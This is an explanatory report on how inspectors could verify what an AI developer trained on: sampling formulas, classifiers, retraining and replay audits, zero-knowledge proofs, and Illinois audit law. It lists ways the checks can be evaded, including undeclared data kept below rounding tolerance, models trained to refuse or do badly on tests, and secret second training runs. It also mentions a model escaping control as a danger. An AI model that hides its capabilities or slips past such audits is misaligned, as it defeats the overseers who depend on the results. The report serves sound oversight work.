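
If a share p of the documents are banned and the inspector reads n documents at random, the chance of finding at least one banned document is

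P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. The table assumes that reading a document takes one minute.

| Share of banned documents | Documents to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 | 200 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours |

The first row is roughly the share of French left in GPT-2's training data. One person could detect that much in about five weeks. If the share were one in a million, the same person would need nearly 30 years.

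Even if the inspector reads 300,000 documents and finds nothing, some banned documents may remain. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model with a public training set of 332 million documents. If one in 100,000 of those were banned, that would be about 3,300 documents.

Skladany suggests that developers disclose a random sample of their data, but a company that draws its own sample can leave out whatever it likes. The company should first give the inspector a hash of every document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The inspector then picks documents at random, and the company can't swap them without changing the codes. Sampling passages in proportion to document length would be better, because otherwise a 300-page handbook and a forum post have the same chance of being picked.

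An automatic classifier can narrow the inspector's search. Suppose it flags 90% of banned documents and mistakenly flags 1% of the others. If one document in 100,000 is banned, about one in 1,100 flagged documents will be banned. The inspector would have to read about 3,300 flagged documents, which takes less than two weeks, instead of 300,000 random ones.

The classifier's false alarms only give the inspector more to read. The documents it misses are a bigger problem, because it tends to miss the same kinds every time, such as a sales trick described in a novel. If the company filtered its data with the same classifier, the company has already deleted everything the classifier can find, and the inspector will wrongly conclude that the data are clean. The inspector therefore needs to use a different classifier and also check a random sample of the documents it didn't flag.

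This works better for virology than for knowledge of people. Two inspectors who disagree about one document in 1,000 can't tell whether the true share is one in 100,000. Scientific papers also contain so many traces of their authors and readers that an inspector would probably find something within hours. A rule about knowledge of people would have to set a maximum share, as China's 5% limit on illegal or harmful content does. That is much easier to check, since about 1,800 random documents are enough to estimate a share near 5% to within one percentage point.

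### Checking what the developer trained on

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a way for a developer to show which data produced a model. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at regular intervals). A verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Choi and colleagues therefore combine several checks that need less computing power.

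The most reliable is to retrain a segment. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences in how chips round numbers mean that the two rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts the segment if

distance between recomputed and reported weights / distance the weights moved during the segment < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

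A cheaper check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. For any document,

memorisation = average prediction error on unseen text − prediction error on the document.

A model's memorization of a document peaks at the checkpoint just after the model trained on it, then fades. Testing 1% of the documents in every segment takes about 1.3% of the computing power used for training.

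Choi and colleagues calculate the training run's random seed from hashes of the data, to stop a developer from inventing a different data set afterwards. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing one character of the data would produce an order that doesn't match the checkpoints. Setting the starting weights from the seed also keeps a developer from secretly starting with a general model's weights.

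These checks were tested mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and some of them on models with up to a billion.

| Form of cheating | What gives it away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting parts of two runs as one | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier text | Caught |
| Inventing checkpoints to hide the jump | No memory of the declared text | Caught |
| Skipping some of the declared data | Too many documents with no sign of memorisation | Caught, even with 5% missing |
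| Adding undeclared data | Retraining gives different weights | Caught only if the verifier retrains the right segment |

Undeclared data are the main worry when a subject is banned. The memorisation check can't find them, because the verifier doesn't have the secret text to test. A burst of extra data may cause a suspiciously large change in the weights, but Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount added in a few segments. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. This is a large gap for a science-only system, which could learn what its raters like during reinforcement learning.

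### How much of a run to repeat

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give a formula for random checks. If k of a run's N steps are false and the auditor repeats s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. If the auditor repeats 10 steps out of 200, the chance is 5% with one false step, 23% with five and 41% with ten.

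If the makers of OPEN-1B had secretly trained it on 2,000 novels, or about 250 million tokens, the novels would fill about 53 of the run's 80,957 steps, most of which processed 4.7 million tokens each. An auditor who repeated a random 1% of all steps would have a 41% chance of repeating at least one of those 53. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat about 5.5% of all steps.

If the developer spread the novels evenly over the whole run, the record of every step would be false, so an inspector could repeat any one of them, but this might not reveal the novels. They would make up less than a thousandth of the data in each step, and their effect could be smaller than the tolerance for rounding.

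Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance by fixing the order in which a computer adds the numbers in every sum. That order affects the last digits of the result, so fixing it makes different kinds of chips produce exactly the same weights. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine and compare the result with the published hash, and many volunteers could check a whole run between them. With this method, training was about five times slower than with standard software.

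OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Training took about 4 × 10²¹ calculations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The Illinois audit law discussed below covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 25,000 times as many. Two thirds of the training data for OPEN-1B came from a general collection of web pages, so this is a demonstration of checking, not of restricting a model's knowledge.

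*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. Software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, along with hashes of the data, and repeats a few randomly chosen steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%. An inspector can then check whether the developer trained on a particular text. But a hash matches only the exact wording, so the check would miss a paraphrased sales manual. The practical version also relies on a program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't tamper with it.

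Xia and colleagues' system covers fine-tuning. The company doing the training seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the audit caught a false record. Concentrating on steps with unusual reported values shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests where the company cheated by changing the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. When the company cheated by skipping steps, which left few unusual values, the audit took 38% longer than one with random checks. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks knowing where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Their system also doesn't check whether the declared data are harmful, so someone would still have to read them.

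### Why a failed test proves little

An inspector can show that a model knows about loss aversion by getting it to explain the idea. If the inspector fails, the model may still know about it, since the question may have been badly worded or the developer may have trained the model to refuse or to do badly on that test. Skladany suggests that governments and paid hackers try to extract banned knowledge. This could expose careless companies, but a failed attempt wouldn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

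If 300 attempts all fail, the same sampling formula shows that the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. The result doesn't limit the success rate for other kinds of attempts, and someone with an open-weight model can make millions of attempts.

Retraining gives stronger evidence, because knowledge that is merely hidden tends to return quickly. The inspector fine-tunes a copy of the model on a little text about the subject and compares its progress with that of two similar models, one that learned the subject and one that didn't. The inspector should also try several forms of tampering, because *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that safeguards which withstand one can fail against another.

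A fast recovery doesn't prove that the company broke the rule, since a very capable model may just learn fast. For facts, the inspector can retrain the model on one set and test it on an unrelated set, as in the unlearning tests described earlier. This is less useful for social skills, because practice with one group of people improves a model's understanding of other people too. A fast recovery is therefore hard to interpret, but a slow one is good evidence that the model lacks social knowledge.

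### Testing for missing knowledge of people

An inspector would usually have only the finished model, without the matching control models that researchers could train. The inspector could start by testing the model on the stories about false beliefs, but for a system that advises engineers, it matters more whether the system can predict what they will approve.

The inspector could collect 1,000 pairs of reports with the same scientific content, where engineers accepted one report and sent the other back. The model would then have to pick the accepted report in each pair. A system with no model of people should be right about half the time, and a score above about 53% would be hard to explain by luck. The pairs would need careful matching, because a model could otherwise score well by recognising better science. The inspector should keep the pairs secret so that the company can't train the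 model to fail.

The inspector could then fine-tune a copy on some of the pairs and test it on reports that other engineers had judged. If a few dozen examples made the copy good at predicting those engineers' judgments, the restriction would offer little protection against a system that works with engineers every day. For the same reason, the inspector should repeat the test after the system has been in use for several months.

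A model could fail to predict engineers' behavior and still mislead them, so the inspector would also need conversations like the ones described earlier about the two alloys.

### What developers disclose

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* covers ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and records how much information their technical reports give about selecting training data for safety.

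| Amount of detail | Models |
|---|---|
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B, GLM-4.5 |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4 |
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 |

Some of these passages are about data used after pre-training. The review didn't judge how well the filters worked, and a developer that doesn't mention filtering may still do it. Only OpenAI reported testing whether harmful fine-tuning could make its model, gpt-oss, dangerous.

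### Independent audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly independent audits from 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework and followed it. If the framework lists removing virology from the training data as a safeguard, the auditor can check that the company removed it, and must have access to all the materials reasonably necessary to do so. If the framework doesn't mention filtering the training data, the auditor has little reason to look at it.

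The Act is about catastrophes, and the dangers it names include a model escaping its developer's control but not persuasion. A company could list the removal of knowledge about people as a safeguard against escape, and the auditor could then check it.

The audit might not apply to a science-only system. The Act covers only models trained on "a broad data set" and designed for general use, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a model trained on physics and chemistry.

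The public may not learn much from the audits. Companies can make auditors work on company premises, limit what notes they take, and black out trade secrets in the report before publishing it. No state body has an explicit right to see the full version, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

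### Secrecy, copyright and cost

Choi and colleagues' method requires a company to show the verifier its data, weights and code. They suggest doing the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Cryptography may eventually make this disclosure unnecessary, because a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains how a company could use one to answer an auditor's question about its data. For example, the company could prove how many documents contain the phrase "loss aversion" without showing any of them.

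*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training as prototypes, and Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for practical use. Proofs about a finished model are much faster. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses texts, then proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters takes about two minutes. An auditor could learn that a model is bad at predicting sales manuals, but not how the company trained it or how quickly it would learn.

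Copyright is another obstacle. Donaghy and colleagues could publish OPEN-1B's data because they used openly licensed collections. A science-only system would need many journal articles that its developer can't republish, so inspectors would have to read them on the developer's premises. A developer that had used articles without permission would also fear that an inspection could create evidence for a lawsuit. Lawmakers could forbid inspectors to report anything except breaches of the training rule, but publishers would object.

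A company might accept 19% more training time in return for a licence, but it would be very unlikely to accept training that takes five times as long unless the model were small or the customer insisted.

### Text written by other models

A company could pass the checks on its data and training and still use documents written by a general model. The documents might not mention people, but the general model would have determined what they explain and how they make it convincing. Reading the documents may not reveal this, as the experts in Ye and colleagues' study found with ordinary-looking data.

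The inspector would therefore need a record of where each document came from and, for machine-written text, which model wrote it and what instructions it was given. Such a record often doesn't exist for text from the web, because people post chatbot answers without saying so. The safest machine-written data, such as the theorems used to train AlphaGeometry, come from simple programs.

### Checks across borders

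For an open-weight model from abroad, there may be no company to inspect. The inspector can still test and retrain the model, but can't reconstruct its training unless the developer published the records.

Choi and colleagues also had rival countries in mind, which may not believe each other's claims about their military AI. Exact replay would help, because inspectors could repeat steps on their own chips without trusting the other side's computers. The inspectors would still need the data, which a military developer is unlikely to hand over.

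All of these methods depend on the developer declaring the training run, so a country could submit one model for inspection and train another in secret. The largest models need data centres that are hard to hide. But OPEN-1B needed only 48 chips for a month, and inspectors would have little chance of finding a run of that size.
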